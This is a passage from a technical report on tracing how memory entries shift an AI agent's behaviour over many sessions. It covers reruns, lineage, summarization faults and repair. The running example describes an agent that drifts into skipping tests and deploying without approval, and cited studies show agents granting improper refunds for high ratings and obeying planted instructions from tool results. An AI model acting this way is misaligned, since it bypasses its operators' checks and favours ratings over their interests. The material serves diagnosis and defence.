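The tests described so far remove something from the current memory store, but the maintenance agent built that store over sixty sessions. An early entry may have affected what the agent did, how the user reacted and what the agent wrote down afterward, and deleting the entry now does not undo those effects. An investigator therefore has to distinguish what would happen if the agent lost the entry now from what would have happened if it had never written the entry.

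### Direct and total effects

Suppose that in session 8 the agent wrote entry A, the note that the user was pleased about a skipped test. Removing A from today's store leaves the score at 60 speed choices, because entry B, the reflection that the team values fast delivery, has the same effect. A's direct (leave-one-out) effect is therefore zero. To find A's total effect, the investigator restores the agent to its state just before it wrote A, blocks that entry, reruns the remaining sessions and then runs the probe set.

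total effect = average S(reruns with A) − average S(reruns without A)

If the reruns with A end at 52 speed choices on average and the reruns without A end at 32, A has a total effect of 20 choices, even though deleting it today changes nothing. In the reruns without A, the agent often never writes B. It also skips fewer tests, so the user has fewer skips to praise.

Both averages have to come from reruns, because the same starting point can lead to different histories by chance, and operators tend to investigate the agents that drifted furthest. Comparing the actual score of 60 with the rerun average of 32 would attribute to A eight points that were probably due to chance.

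The total effect can also be smaller than the direct one. Removing entry C, the rule to ask for approval only before large deployments, lowers today's score by 15. But if the agent hadn't written C in session 30, it might have written a similar rule the next time a small deployment had to wait for approval. The reruns without C would then end with nearly the same scores as the reruns with it.

An operator who wants to repair this agent needs to know the direct effects of its memory entries, including the effects of entries in combination. Total effects are more useful for preventing the same drift in the next agent, because they show which early events started it.

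Rerunning weeks of work is much harder than replaying one decision. The user's recorded messages stop making sense once the agent behaves differently. For example, the user may have thanked the agent for finishing early, but in the rerun it spent the night running tests. A second language model usually has to play the user, so the estimated total effect depends partly on how readily that model expresses approval.

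### How one entry leads to others

A memory entry affects the agent's actions, which then produce new entries. If A leads the agent to skip another slow test and the user is pleased again, the agent will find two such notes the next time it searches for advice on testing.

A toy model called a Pólya urn illustrates how much early entries can matter. A memory store starts with nine notes about full test runs and one about a shortcut. In each session, the agent draws one note at random, does what it describes and adds a new note of the same kind. The expected share of shortcut notes is still 10% after sixty sessions, but individual histories can end well above or below that.

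If the store starts with a second shortcut note, the expected share rises to 2 in 11, or 18%, and stays there, so the extra note has a total effect of about 8 percentage points. After sixty sessions the store holds 71 notes, and deleting the extra one lowers the share by only about 1 point, because most of its influence is now in notes that the agent wrote later.

In this model, the user reacts the same way to both kinds of work. Chance alone would then very rarely produce a drift like the maintenance agent's. In the long run, only about 3 in 10,000 such stores would end with more than 60% shortcut notes. A steady rise is much more likely if shortcuts earn more praise than careful work and therefore leave more notes.

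### A sudden collapse at round 60

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran a loop of this kind with a customer service agent. One language model played a customer and wrote a request. The agent read the request along with its memory and chose an action, such as explaining a policy, arranging an exchange or giving a refund. Another model scored the reply, and the score and comments went into the agent's memory before the next request. The agent's prompt contained examples of past successes and failures, and the success rate of each action so far.

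The researchers ran this loop for 100 rounds with Qwen2.5-72B, a now outdated model, and gave the agent ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. Shao and colleagues conclude that this taught the agent to associate refunds with high ratings. In the same paper, models that retrained their own weights became less safe gradually.

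The experiment resembles the maintenance agent's case fairly closely. Nobody attacked the agent, its weights stayed fixed, and it came to favor high ratings over its employer's interests. But the experiment was run only once, and ten queries give a rough measurement, since the true unsafe rate could be as high as about 31% even if all ten answers are safe. The researchers identified the cause by reading the logs and didn't rerun the later rounds without the refund, so the refund's total effect is unknown.

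The feedback may also have been unrealistic. The evaluator prompt printed in the paper is for a drone sales scenario and tells the simulated customer to give a high score only if the seller lies about the product. If the service scenario had similar incentives, the agent learned what its environment rewarded, and the experiment provides little evidence about how often real users would teach an agent the same thing.

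### One entry or a threshold

A sudden change can result from many entries together. Suppose that explanations have succeeded in 39 of 50 sessions (78%) and refunds in 7 of 9 (just under 78%). An agent that always picks the action with the better record will give explanations. One more successful refund brings the refund record to 8 of 10, or 80%, and the agent switches to refunds for every request. The tenth refund completed the change, but any successful refund would have done the same, and the seven earlier successes were just as necessary.

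Retrieval creates similar thresholds. If an agent retrieves the four highest-ranked entries, an entry that moves from fifth place to fourth goes from no influence to full influence. Infrequent testing can also make a change look more sudden than it was. If tests come every ten rounds, a decline spread over rounds 51 to 60 looks like a single drop.

An investigator who has saved copies of the store can distinguish these explanations by adding entries to earlier copies and running the test queries. The table gives the behavior expected if the rewarded refund was enough by itself, and the behavior expected if many successes had built up to a threshold.

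| Store used for the replay | One refund was enough | Many entries reached a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Round 50, plus the rewarded refund | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Round 50, plus a different successful refund | Safe | Unsafe |
| Round 20, plus the rewarded refund | Unsafe | Safe |

In an agent like this one, the investigator also has to recalculate the success rates in the prompt. Otherwise the refund would still count toward its action's success rate even after the investigator removed its memory entry.

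Removing the entry about the rewarded refund from the round-60 store is less informative. If the agent becomes safe again, either explanation could be right. If it stays unsafe, the refund may still have started the change, because that entry could have influenced others the agent wrote before round 60.

### Other tests of accumulated experience

Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent that had summarized lessons from three rounds of work on 50 ordinary software problems. Without the lessons, the agent refused 99.4% of 160 requests to write malicious code. With the lessons in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The lessons came from repairing software, so someone looking for an entry that encourages malware would probably not find one.

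This result concerns a conflict between two goals, completing a task and refusing to cause harm, so it is more relevant to priorities than a rise in wrong answers would be. However, the researchers did not include a neutral store for comparison. The prompt with the lessons also encouraged the agent to learn from them. When the researchers instead told it to treat memories as references and decide independently, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, so the wording around the memories caused part of the drop.

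In another experiment, Shao and colleagues hand-wrote short histories of actions and scores and gave them to seven models, each history followed by a new request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with eleven newer models. The test has 40 cases, ten in each of four fields. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses across the eleven models.

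| Field | No memory | With memory | With memory and a protective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The no-memory baseline matters most in sales, where the models were already unsafe in about half of the cases. In service, almost all of the unsafe behavior came from memory.

The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0 to 100% in service but stayed at 0 in finance, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without memory. The protective prompt eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but had no effect in service. Two other models did worse in sales with the prompt, but only by two cases out of ten, which could be chance.

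These cases measure how a finished memory affects one decision. They confirm that a record of rewarded behavior can change what many models do. Because the histories are fixed, the cases provide no evidence about how quickly such a record forms or which added entry changes the decision.

### Influence that misses the first action

Delayed effects also occur within a single session. In the web tasks mentioned at the start, Chen and colleagues found that models often followed wrong advice at the first step. Their second benchmark has 231 longer browser tasks, typically 15 steps each. In those tasks, wrong advice that stayed visible throughout rarely changed the first action, but almost every attempt failed.

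| Model | First action changed | Success without memory | Success with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.9% | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.4% | 22.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.8% | 12.1% | 1.3% |

The advice described a strategy that the agent could follow only when it reached the right page. In one task, the agent has to refund an order to a particular destination. The wrong advice is to click the large refund button and let the system choose where the money goes. An agent that follows this advice can find the order in the same way as one that doesn't, and the two differ only at the refund form. Advice about an unrelated task left success rates nearly unchanged, so extra text alone doesn't explain the failures.

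In 45 to 61% of the runs with wrong advice, the agent later returned to the actions it would have taken without memory. This seldom saved the task, because an agent can't take back a form it has submitted. Similarly, a maintenance agent could resume its full tests after a hasty release and still have a new memory entry saying that the release went smoothly.

Wrong advice did more harm when it was shown repeatedly. In the three models for which Chen and colleagues could calculate a ratio, wrong advice that stayed visible at every step of the shorter web tasks did 1.2 to 4.8 times as much harm as advice shown only at the first step. They also found almost no harm on a benchmark with tasks of about three steps, but that benchmark differs from the others in more than task length, so the comparison is only suggestive.

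These tests used deliberately wrong advice on tasks that each had a correct outcome, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to an agent whose priorities shifted on their own, though the delay before it appears probably does. Entry B is even less specific than a strategy for a web page. The maintenance agent may open the ticket, read the logs and write the same fix with or without Entry B, then behave differently only when it is time to test.

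### What a retrieval log can't determine

Since reruns are expensive, an operator may prefer to use existing records, such as a retrieval log that lists which entries the agent retrieved in each session and how the session ended. But if the agent always retrieves the same number of entries, the operator can't determine from the log what any one of them contributed. Behnam illustrates why with four memories and six episodes, one for each possible pair of memories.

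Six results may not be enough to determine the four contributions, because the baseline is also unknown. The baseline is the result the agent would get with nothing retrieved. Suppose the outcome is the percentage of speed choices and the contributions add together. The two explanations below use invented numbers.

| | Baseline | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 10 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
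| Second explanation | 0 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Both predict 45% when the agent retrieves notes 1 and 2, because 10 + 20 + 15 = 0 + 25 + 20. They also agree on the other five pairs. According to the first explanation, note 4 is harmless, while according to the second, it adds 5 points. Repeating the six episodes a thousand times wouldn't help an investigator choose between them. In general, raising every contribution by s and lowering the baseline by 2s leaves each prediction unchanged:

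(b − 2s) + (vᵢ + s) + (vⱼ + s) = b + vᵢ + vⱼ

An episode with a different number of memories distinguishes the two explanations. If the agent retrieves only note 1, the first explanation predicts 30% and the second 25%. Behnam adds one episode with a single memory and one with three, after which all four contributions can be calculated from the log. If the contributions are additive, running similar tasks with an empty store would also work, because it measures the baseline directly.

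Behnam's theorem extends this to any fixed number k of memories, because lowering the baseline by ks offsets raising every value by s. If each outcome is either success or failure, and neither is ever certain, no estimation method will reliably approach the true values as the log grows.

The theorem assumes that the expected outcome of an episode depends only on the query and the set of retrieved memories, and that at most d memories can interact at once. The second assumption is harmless here, because a value that the log can't determine in the additive case remains undetermined when memories interact. However, interactions make the remedy harder, since determining all of them requires at least d + 1 different retrieval sizes.

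The first assumption is doubtful for an agent that changes its own environment. A session may go badly because the agent disabled a test suite three weeks earlier, under the influence of an entry it has since deleted. In the log, the bad result would then count against whichever entries the agent retrieved in the later session. Even under good conditions, these values measure only what an entry contributes when the agent retrieves it, and omit its effects through the entries it led to. As Behnam acknowledges, they may also be only associations, because an entry's effects are easily confused with those of the tasks for which the agent retrieves it.

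### Entries that always appear together

Varying the number of retrieved memories doesn't help distinguish between entries that the agent always retrieves together, because the operator can at best determine their combined value from the log. Behnam's method, LEDGER, treats such entries as one unit. This is often good enough for a repair, since the operator may have to remove all of them anyway. LEDGER groups entries only by their retrieval histories, so it can join unrelated notes, and it leaves near-duplicates separate if the agent retrieved them in different sessions.

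LEDGER gives an estimate and a confidence interval for each value that the log determines, and labels the rest undetermined. Standard estimation methods instead produce a number for every entry without indicating which numbers are arbitrary. On fourteen memory benchmarks in 55 configurations, the logs from ordinary retrieval determined no values.

LEDGER also uses the varied retrieval described earlier. In the main experiment, it retrieved 3, 5 or 8 memories at a time. About 40% of these were the least-used memories among the 20 most relevant, and the rest were the closest matches. Varying only the number retrieved determined almost nothing, because the five best matches for a question always include the three best.

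Accuracy on factual questions fell by 2.6 points. Nearly all of that loss came from questions where ordinary retrieval had already found all the evidence, on which accuracy fell by 6.9 points. On a benchmark of long conversations, where ordinary retrieval missed most of the evidence, accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

LEDGER determined about 80% of the values, but this may be hard to reproduce in a working agent. The experiment repeated each of 300 questions 24 times, while a maintenance agent may see a particular problem only once. In a planned test on three other benchmarks, the remedy determined only 46%, 13% and 8% of the values, below the targets set in advance. A growing store makes this harder, because each new entry's value remains undetermined until the agent has retrieved the entry in enough different combinations.

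The theorem applies to logs in which the agent's usual retrieval determined which entries appeared together, so it doesn't rule out deliberate replay. An investigator who removes entries at random, as ContextCite does, creates sets of different sizes that don't always contain one another. With enough of these sets, the investigator can work out each entry's contribution if the contributions are additive. Behnam gives this as the reason designed experiments succeed where passive logs fail.

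### How many runs it takes

Replay makes an effect measurable in principle, but chance still limits how small an effect an investigator can detect. A common standard is 5% significance and 80% power. The first figure is the risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the second is the probability of detecting a difference of the expected size. The number of independent trials needed in each group is then

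n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of speed choices and p̄ is their average. Telling 60% from 45%, the difference that entry C makes, takes about 173 trials with C and 173 without it. Telling 60% from 55% takes about 1,530 in each group. An effect one-third as large needs roughly nine times as many trials.

These numbers are realistic for direct effects, because the investigator can run many dilemmas with the same two stores. For total effects, the sample size is the number of rerun histories. All 100 dilemmas at the end of a rerun use the store from that one history, so chance events in that history can affect all of them. Running more dilemmas measures the effect of that store more precisely but doesn't show how other histories would have ended.

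Suppose chance events during the reruns make their true final scores vary with a standard deviation of 16 points. Detecting a total effect of 15 points would then take about 19 reruns with the entry and 19 without it, even if the agent answered 100 dilemmas after each one. Five reruns of each kind could reliably detect only effects of about 29 points or more, and would miss A's invented total effect of 20 points more than half the time.

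Even with only five reruns per entry, rerunning all sixty sessions for each of forty entries takes 60 × 5 × 40 = 12,000 sessions, and each of them may involve hours of tool use. With 19 reruns per entry, the total rises to 45,600. Starting each rerun at the session in which the agent wrote the entry roughly halves the number of sessions if the entries are spread evenly over time. But each entry then needs its own comparison runs from the same point, which add back about as many sessions as the later start removes.

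Detecting the drift takes much less testing than explaining it. The operator can run the 100 dilemmas on an empty store and on twelve copies saved five sessions apart, for a total of 1,300 dilemmas. A straight line fitted to the scores would estimate the average rise to within about 0.15 points per session, which is easily precise enough to detect a true rise of 0.83. The scores may also show when most of the change happened. If it happened between sessions 20 and 35, for example, the investigator can concentrate on the entries from those sessions.

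The investigator could also block a whole kind of entry instead of testing forty entries one by one. This could mean rerunning the sixty sessions 19 times as before and 19 times with the agent unable to write reflections, for a total of 2,280 sessions. If the agent ends near 50 speed choices with reflections and near 15 without them, the drift depends heavily on reflections. The operator could then change how the agent writes reflections without knowing which one started the drift.

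## Tracing entries that have been summarized or rewritten

An investigator can only remove an entry that still exists, but many agents regularly condense their memory. Suppose that after session 60, the maintenance agent merges entries A and B with three harmless notes into a single summary, S, and deletes the originals.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| A | The user was pleased when the agent skipped the slow tests |
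| B | The team values fast delivery |
| D | Each service has its own release schedule |
| E | The user is in meetings most mornings |
| F | The build takes ten minutes |
| S, which replaces all five | The team prefers quick, independent delivery |

Entry C, the rule to ask before deploying only when the change is large, stays in the store. The agent now chooses speed in 70 of 100 dilemmas instead of 60, although no new information has entered its memory.

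If the operator now asks which entry is responsible, the obvious answer is S, because the agent can no longer read the others. The preference for speed came from the notes behind S, but the summarizing also contributed. A described one occasion and D described a calendar, and the model that wrote S turned both into general preferences.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that suggest the writing step can matter in this way. In PASB, a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes expressed the claim with more confidence than the user had, and editing the notes made agents rely on the claim less. In MemForm, changing the order in which an agent consolidated its experiences could change its later behavior, even when each experience was valid. PASB concerns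 belief in a claim rather than a choice between goals, but rewriting "the user was pleased" as "the team prefers" adds certainty in a similar way.

### Measuring the summary, then rebuilding it

Tracing through a summary takes two stages. The investigator first measures the leave-one-out effect of S, as for any other entry. Removing S leaves C in the store and lowers the score from 70 speed choices to 25, so S has an effect of 45. *MemCredit* (2026) measures the memories of web agents in much the same way.

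If a copy of the five notes survives, the investigator can also put them back in place of S, which returns the score to 60. The notes alone account for 35 of the 45 choices, and condensing them added the other 10.

In the second stage, the investigator gives the summarizing model its original prompt and the same notes with one left out, puts the new summary in the store and runs the probe set again:

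effect of note i through S = average score(summaries of all notes) − average score(summaries without note i)

The formula uses averages because a model may word a summary differently each time. One attempt may contain "quick" and the next "efficient," so the investigator needs several summaries of each version, including the version with all five notes. The results might look like this:

| Notes given to the summarizing model | Average speed choices |
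|---|---|
| All five | 70 |
| All but A, or all but B | 70 |
| All but A and B | 35 |
| All but D | 60 |
| All but E, or all but F | 70 |

Leaving out only A or only B changes nothing, because either one is enough to put "quick" into the summary. A and B were redundant in the store and still are in the summary, so the investigator finds their joint effect of 35 only by omitting both. D accounts for the remaining 10. It supplies the word "independent," which the agent evidently takes as a reason not to wait for approval. D had no effect as a separate note about release schedules, so its influence would disappear if the software either left it out or kept the five notes apart.

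With five summaries for each of the seven versions, this takes 35 summaries and 3,500 dilemmas, far less than rerunning sixty sessions. But the result covers only part of A's total effect, because it leaves out everything A changed in the sessions before the merge.

The investigator can also test the wording by giving the model all five notes and instructing it to tie each remark to the occasion it came from. If the score falls to 40, most of the effect of S came from its generality. *ReplayLens* (2026) similarly examines whether an agent's decision depends on the score, label or position of an item in a stored history of past outcomes. The equivalent test for S would be to replace "quick" and "independent" separately.

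### What lineage can show

For the second stage, the investigator needs the lineage of S, which is the record of the earlier entries and events it was written from. The lineage lists the candidates but doesn't show which of them mattered. In the example, E and F have the same recorded link to S as A does, but leaving them out has no effect.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what a model read and wrote from what influenced it. Software can log that a model read a note and wrote a summary. Investigators have to infer whether the summary or the agent's later behavior would have been different without the note, for example by removing the note and replaying the step.

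Wang and colleagues also classify links by whether the software recorded them as it ran, a person or a model inferred them afterward, or the agent declared them. If S ended with "based on sessions 8 and 21," that would be a declared link. Declared links are the weakest kind because a model can cite notes it didn't use and leave out ones it did. Timing doesn't establish a link either, since the agent may have written S just after a session about release schedules without drawing on that session.

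To carry out both stages, an investigator needs the following records:

- Earlier versions of the memory store, to recover the deleted notes.
- The complete input of the summarizing model, including any older summaries it had in view.
- The summarizing prompt, the version of the model and its settings.
- Retrieval logs, to check whether S was in the context when the agent made its choices.

In a system like OpenClaw, where frequent recall helps a note become permanent, the retrieval logs may also show why A lasted long enough to enter the summary. Anthropic's dreaming process leaves the input store unchanged, so it is easy to compare the memories before and after. With saved versions of the agent's identity file, the operator of MJ Rathbun could have found out when the lines about free speech and not standing down first appeared.

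The records need protection, particularly if an agent has permission to edit its own files. Wang and colleagues found no safeguards against later changes to the logs in the published descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. Without earlier versions, an investigator can still measure the effect of S, but would have to reconstruct A and the other notes from old transcripts, if those exist, before rebuilding the summary.

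### How many sources a summary has

The best measurements of how far lineage narrows the search come from privacy research. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) presents LinEra, which makes a message and everything derived from it unreadable when a user asks the agent to forget the message. LinEra encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of the memory's sources, so destroying a message's key makes every memory derived from it unreadable, wherever copies are stored.

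LinEra has to identify the sources of each memory, and the researchers compared two rules for doing so. The "sound" rule counts everything that was in the model's context when it wrote the memory. The "attributed" rule counts only the three items in that context closest in meaning to the new memory. To test the rules, the researchers planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations. They had a 7-billion-parameter model summarize the conversations session by session, then had LinEra forget the secrets. Nothing leaked under the sound rule, but under the attributed rule the topics of 13 secrets could still be learned from readable memories, because the rule had not linked those memories to the messages they came from.

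The sound rule avoids missing sources by including a large number of them. When the model summarized whole sessions with some of its earlier memories in view, the average memory traced back to about 181 turns, where a turn is one message in a conversation. Forgetting a random 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When the same model wrote notes from four turns at a time, with no earlier memories in view, the average memory traced back to 3.8 turns, and forgetting 1% of the turns erased only 3.8% of the derived memories.

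A simple formula describes both results. A memory with f source turns survives only if the user forgets none of them, so if the user forgets a random share p of all turns,

probability that the memory is lost = 1 − (1 − p)^f

With p = 0.01, the formula gives just under 4% for f = 3.8 and 84% for f = 181. The second figure is too high because the number of sources varies widely between memories. When Ameur and colleagues averaged the formula over the actual numbers of sources, the prediction fell to 77.2%, fairly close to the measured 73.0%.

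For an investigator, f is the number of turns that could have influenced an entry. When memories were written from whole sessions, the average entry's lineage covered roughly 30% of a conversation of about 600 turns. This rules out most of the conversation but leaves 181 turns to test by omitting them one by one or in groups. With four-turn windows, the average entry leaves only four. Long chains of summaries are part of the problem, but the amount of text the model has in view when it writes matters most. In an earlier run with a smaller model, forgetting 1% of the turns would have erased 74.8% of the memories. The researchers calculated that it would still have erased 59.7% if the model had read the original turns in place of its older summaries.

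Small windows did not reduce accuracy in this study. On questions about the ten conversations, the four-turn notes scored 31.8 and the session summaries 27.8, on a scale where 100 means the answers match perfectly. But four turns are seldom enough to draw a general lesson from, even though they are often enough to state a fact. The maintenance agent wrote B because it could read A together with similar notes from several sessions. An agent limited to four turns might never write B, which could prevent some drift. In an agent that does write reflections, however, lineage will be least precise for the entries most likely to shift its priorities.

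The sound rule also comes with a proof that a memory outside a message's lineage contains nothing from that message. The proof can't be used to rule out entries as causes in the maintenance agent's case, because it assumes that the sources are independent of one another, and the agent's sources are not. For example, if entry A leads the agent to skip a test and the user praises the quick result, the praise enters memory as a new message with no recorded link to A. To record such links, the software would have to connect each user message to the actions that prompted it, and each action to the entries in the context at the time. After sixty sessions, almost every entry would then have almost every earlier entry in its lineage.

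### Finding the first faulty step

Memories can also go wrong at steps other than summarization. For example, an agent may store a user's preference correctly, overwrite it during a later update and give a wrong answer weeks afterward. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the step that caused such a failure.

They first turn the agent's log into a graph with two kinds of nodes. Variables are pieces of data, such as messages, notes, summaries and prompts. Operations are the steps that produce new data from old, such as a model call, a search or a filter. Arrows lead from each variable to the operations that use it, and from each operation to its results. Developers record the arrows by adding tracing statements to the memory software. An entry that changes gets a new node for each version. In the maintenance agent's graph, arrows would lead from the five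 notes to a summarizing operation and from there to S. The graphs in the study averaged about 2,263 nodes.

The goal is to find what Deng and colleagues call the earliest decisive faulty operation. An operation qualifies if its output is wrong, every operation upstream of it worked correctly, and the final answer would have been right once its output was corrected and everything downstream worked perfectly. If several operations qualify, the earliest one counts. The researchers judged the third condition from the record and did not measure it by rerunning the agent with the corrected output, because a rerun would be very expensive and a later step might fail anyway.

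The search for this operation works as follows:

1. The software looks for the original messages that best match the question and its correct answer, and puts them on a list together with the question.
2. A language model takes the earliest item on the list and inspects every operation that used or produced it.
3. If those operations worked correctly, the model adds their relevant results to the list and repeats the previous step.
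4. The search ends when the model finds a faulty operation or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

A variant leaves out the arrows and lets the model search the descriptions of all operations by keyword.

To test the method, five of the researchers annotated 160 failures, 40 from each of four memory systems. Three of them labeled each case independently, and they settled cases without a majority by discussion. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 identified the operation the annotators had chosen. The baseline method gives GPT-5.4 the log as flat text. It comes from the same toolkit that, in the study of the misattribution gap, attributed the effects of a planted document to the model.

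| Memory system | Flat log | MemTrace | Keyword variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire history in the context | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| Raw text, found by search | 53% | 66% | 88% |
| Mem0, which extracts and updates facts | 5% | 59% | 55% |
| EverMemOS, with a complex retrieval process | 18% | 8% | 35% |
| All four | 19% | 38% | 46% |

Mem0 is the most similar to the maintenance agent because it rewrites existing entries, and following the arrows worked slightly better on it than searching by keyword. The keyword variant tended to jump to the late steps near the final answer, which helps when the fault is in retrieval but not when it is in an early update. Newer models than GPT-5.4 would probably score higher. On the three systems other than the full history, MemTrace's accuracy rose from 44% to 58% when the researchers supplied the messages that contained the evidence and a description of how the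 memory system worked.

Even an unreliable diagnosis can help with repairs. Deng and colleagues used MemTrace to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, and Mem0's score on a set of memory questions rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When they had the prompts rewritten without the diagnosis, the score fell to 44.7%.

### When no step is wrong

MemTrace uses the correct answer to establish that there was a failure, to help choose where the search begins, and to judge each operation. A dilemma between speed and reliability has no correct answer. The operator of the maintenance agent can still call it a failure when the agent puts speed first too often, but that standard doesn't help judge the individual updates. A is true, B is fair, and S would pass as a summary of the five notes. If no operation produced a wrong output, none meets the definition, and a model that has to name one will probably pick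 whichever looks most suspicious.

The investigator can avoid the question of fault by measuring behavior instead. With saved copies of the store, the contribution of each update is

contribution of update t = score(store after t) − score(store before t)

The updates' contributions add up exactly to the total change, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. By this measure, the merge that produced S contributed 10 speed choices, whether or not S is a good summary.

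This measure has its own weaknesses. It credits all 35 of the choices A and B share to A and none to B, because the agent wrote A first. Most updates also shift the score too little to measure, so the method works best for the few that rewrite much of the store at once. An operator could run the probe set before and after each of these large updates, and check the smaller ones only if the score rises between one large update and the next.

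### Lessons that repeated rewriting adds

The model might rewrite S at later merges. "The team prefers quick, independent delivery" could become "deliver quickly and avoid waiting for others" at the next merge, and later "deploy without waiting for approval." Each version is a plausible rewording of the one before, so a reviewer who compares each version only with its predecessor could approve every step. Comparing the newest version with the original notes would show that nobody on the team said anything like it.

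*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* shows that repeated rewriting produces lessons that the evidence doesn't support. The researchers chose 19 colored-grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and let it write lessons from the correct solutions. When the model summarized all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the update schedule caused the difference.

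The researchers also tried letting the model only add entries during an update, which raised accuracy by about 7 points. Also hiding the earlier lessons while the model wrote new ones raised it by another 20 points, to 70.0%. The paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but these figures suggest that having the earlier lessons in view reduced accuracy more. Older summaries therefore belong in the lineage of S even if the model copied no words from them.

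Some of the faulty lessons had lost the conditions under which they applied. In a simulated household, lessons from one task misled the agent on a similar task that differed by a cleaning step. The researchers also used a model to label memory entries from 15 simulated science tasks. By its labels, overgeneralized entries accumulated about five times as fast in a memory that combined all the tasks as in memories written for one task at a time. The researchers tried the first stage of tracing on a shopping agent as well. When they removed a single entry from its condensed memory, its success rate rose. The entry had led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought the product.

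Ordinary summarizing caused these faults, so the maintenance agent could develop them too. How they would shift its priorities is less certain, because a lesson that loses its conditions could make an agent too cautious as easily as too hasty. If the user had once praised the agent for waiting, summarizing might have produced a rule to wait for approval before fixing every typo.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic drift" for the gradual distortion of facts through summarizing. It proposes that software check each consolidated entry for consistency before storing it. The proposal is a conceptual design without measurements. A check for contradictions would probably accept S, since nothing in the store contradicts it.

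### Original entries and later copies

An entry's content can outlast the entry itself. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a planted instruction through five memory systems. The instruction appeared once, in the result of a tool call, and the agent then continued with ordinary tasks for up to a few dozen sessions. The researchers compared the memory store before and after the session with the instruction, and labeled each new or altered entry containing it an "original". They called it persistence when the agent later retrieved an original, and propagation when it retrieved an entry from a later session that carried the same content.

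The table covers the sessions in which the agent retrieved any of the planted content and shows where that content came from.

| Memory system | Only original entries | Only later entries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| Graphiti | 82% | 5% | 13% |
| Letta | 77% | 2% | 21% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 1% | 21% |
| Memora | 62% | 7% | 31% |

In most of these sessions, the original entry was the only source. But in 18 to 40% of them, depending on the system, at least one later entry also carried the content. An investigator who stopped after finding the original would have missed those copies. Removing the original could also have almost no effect in such sessions, for the same reason that removing A has no effect when B is present.

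Retrieval still does not show that an entry influenced the agent. The agent carried out the planted instruction in only 14 to 24% of the sessions in which it retrieved the content. The contents of the store can also be misleading. In one Graphiti run that the researchers inspected, the store contained the instruction word for word, but the facts the agent retrieved did not include it.

Yang and colleagues could recognize the copies because they had written the instruction themselves and could give its text to the model that judged each entry. Nobody planted anything in the maintenance agent's store, so an investigator would have to decide what to search for. A search for praise of skipped tests might miss S, which mentions neither praise nor skipped tests. It would certainly miss a note that the last release went smoothly, even if the agent wrote that note only because A had led it to release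 early. Matching content therefore finds too few descendants, while listing everything in the writing model's context finds too many. An investigator could choose candidates from the longer list, then rebuild S without them to see which ones change the agent's choices, removing them in groups if the list is long.

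## Whether removing the entries restores the original behavior

Once the operator knows which entries matter, they can try deleting them. This works for the maintenance agent at session 60, where removing A, B and C lowers the number of speed choices from 60 to 10. Suppose, though, that the agent never merged its entries and the operator finds the cause only at session 80. During those twenty additional sessions under the influence of A, B and C, the agent has written a note that the last four releases went smoothly, a release checklist that leaves out the slow tests, and a script that deploys without the approval step. It still chooses speed in 60 dilemmas, but removing A, B and C now lowers that number only to 32.

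### What counts as restored

One possible target for restoration is the agent's behavior with an empty memory store. An operator can nearly always restore this behavior by clearing the memory, since the weights have not changed. The exception is when the agent has changed something outside its memory. For example, a test suite it disabled in session 40 stays disabled. Clearing the memory also deletes the build commands and everything else useful the agent learned.

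Another target is the agent's behavior at an earlier date. The operator can measure this directly with a saved copy of the store from session 20. But the agent wrote A in session 8, so it might already score 25 with that copy. Restoring the copy also discards the useful notes from sixty later sessions.

The operator usually wants the behavior the agent would have had at session 80 if it had never written A, B and C but had learned everything else. Suppose the user announced in session 70 that the demo server no longer needs the full tests. This legitimate instruction justifies choosing speed in four more of the dilemmas. The right target is then 14 speed choices, and a repair that brought the agent back to 10 would have gone too far. No saved copy can provide this number because the agent never had a memory store with everything else but without A, B and C. The operator has to estimate it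 from reruns, or decide which entries are legitimate and test a store that contains only those.

The part of the change that remains after a repair is the residual drift:

residual drift = (S(after repair) − S(target)) / (S(before repair) − S(target))

Residual drift is 0 if the repair was complete, 1 if it achieved nothing, and negative if the agent is now more cautious than it should be. For the maintenance agent, it is (32 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.44 with the empty store as the target, and (32 − 14) / (60 − 14) = 0.39 with the target of 14.

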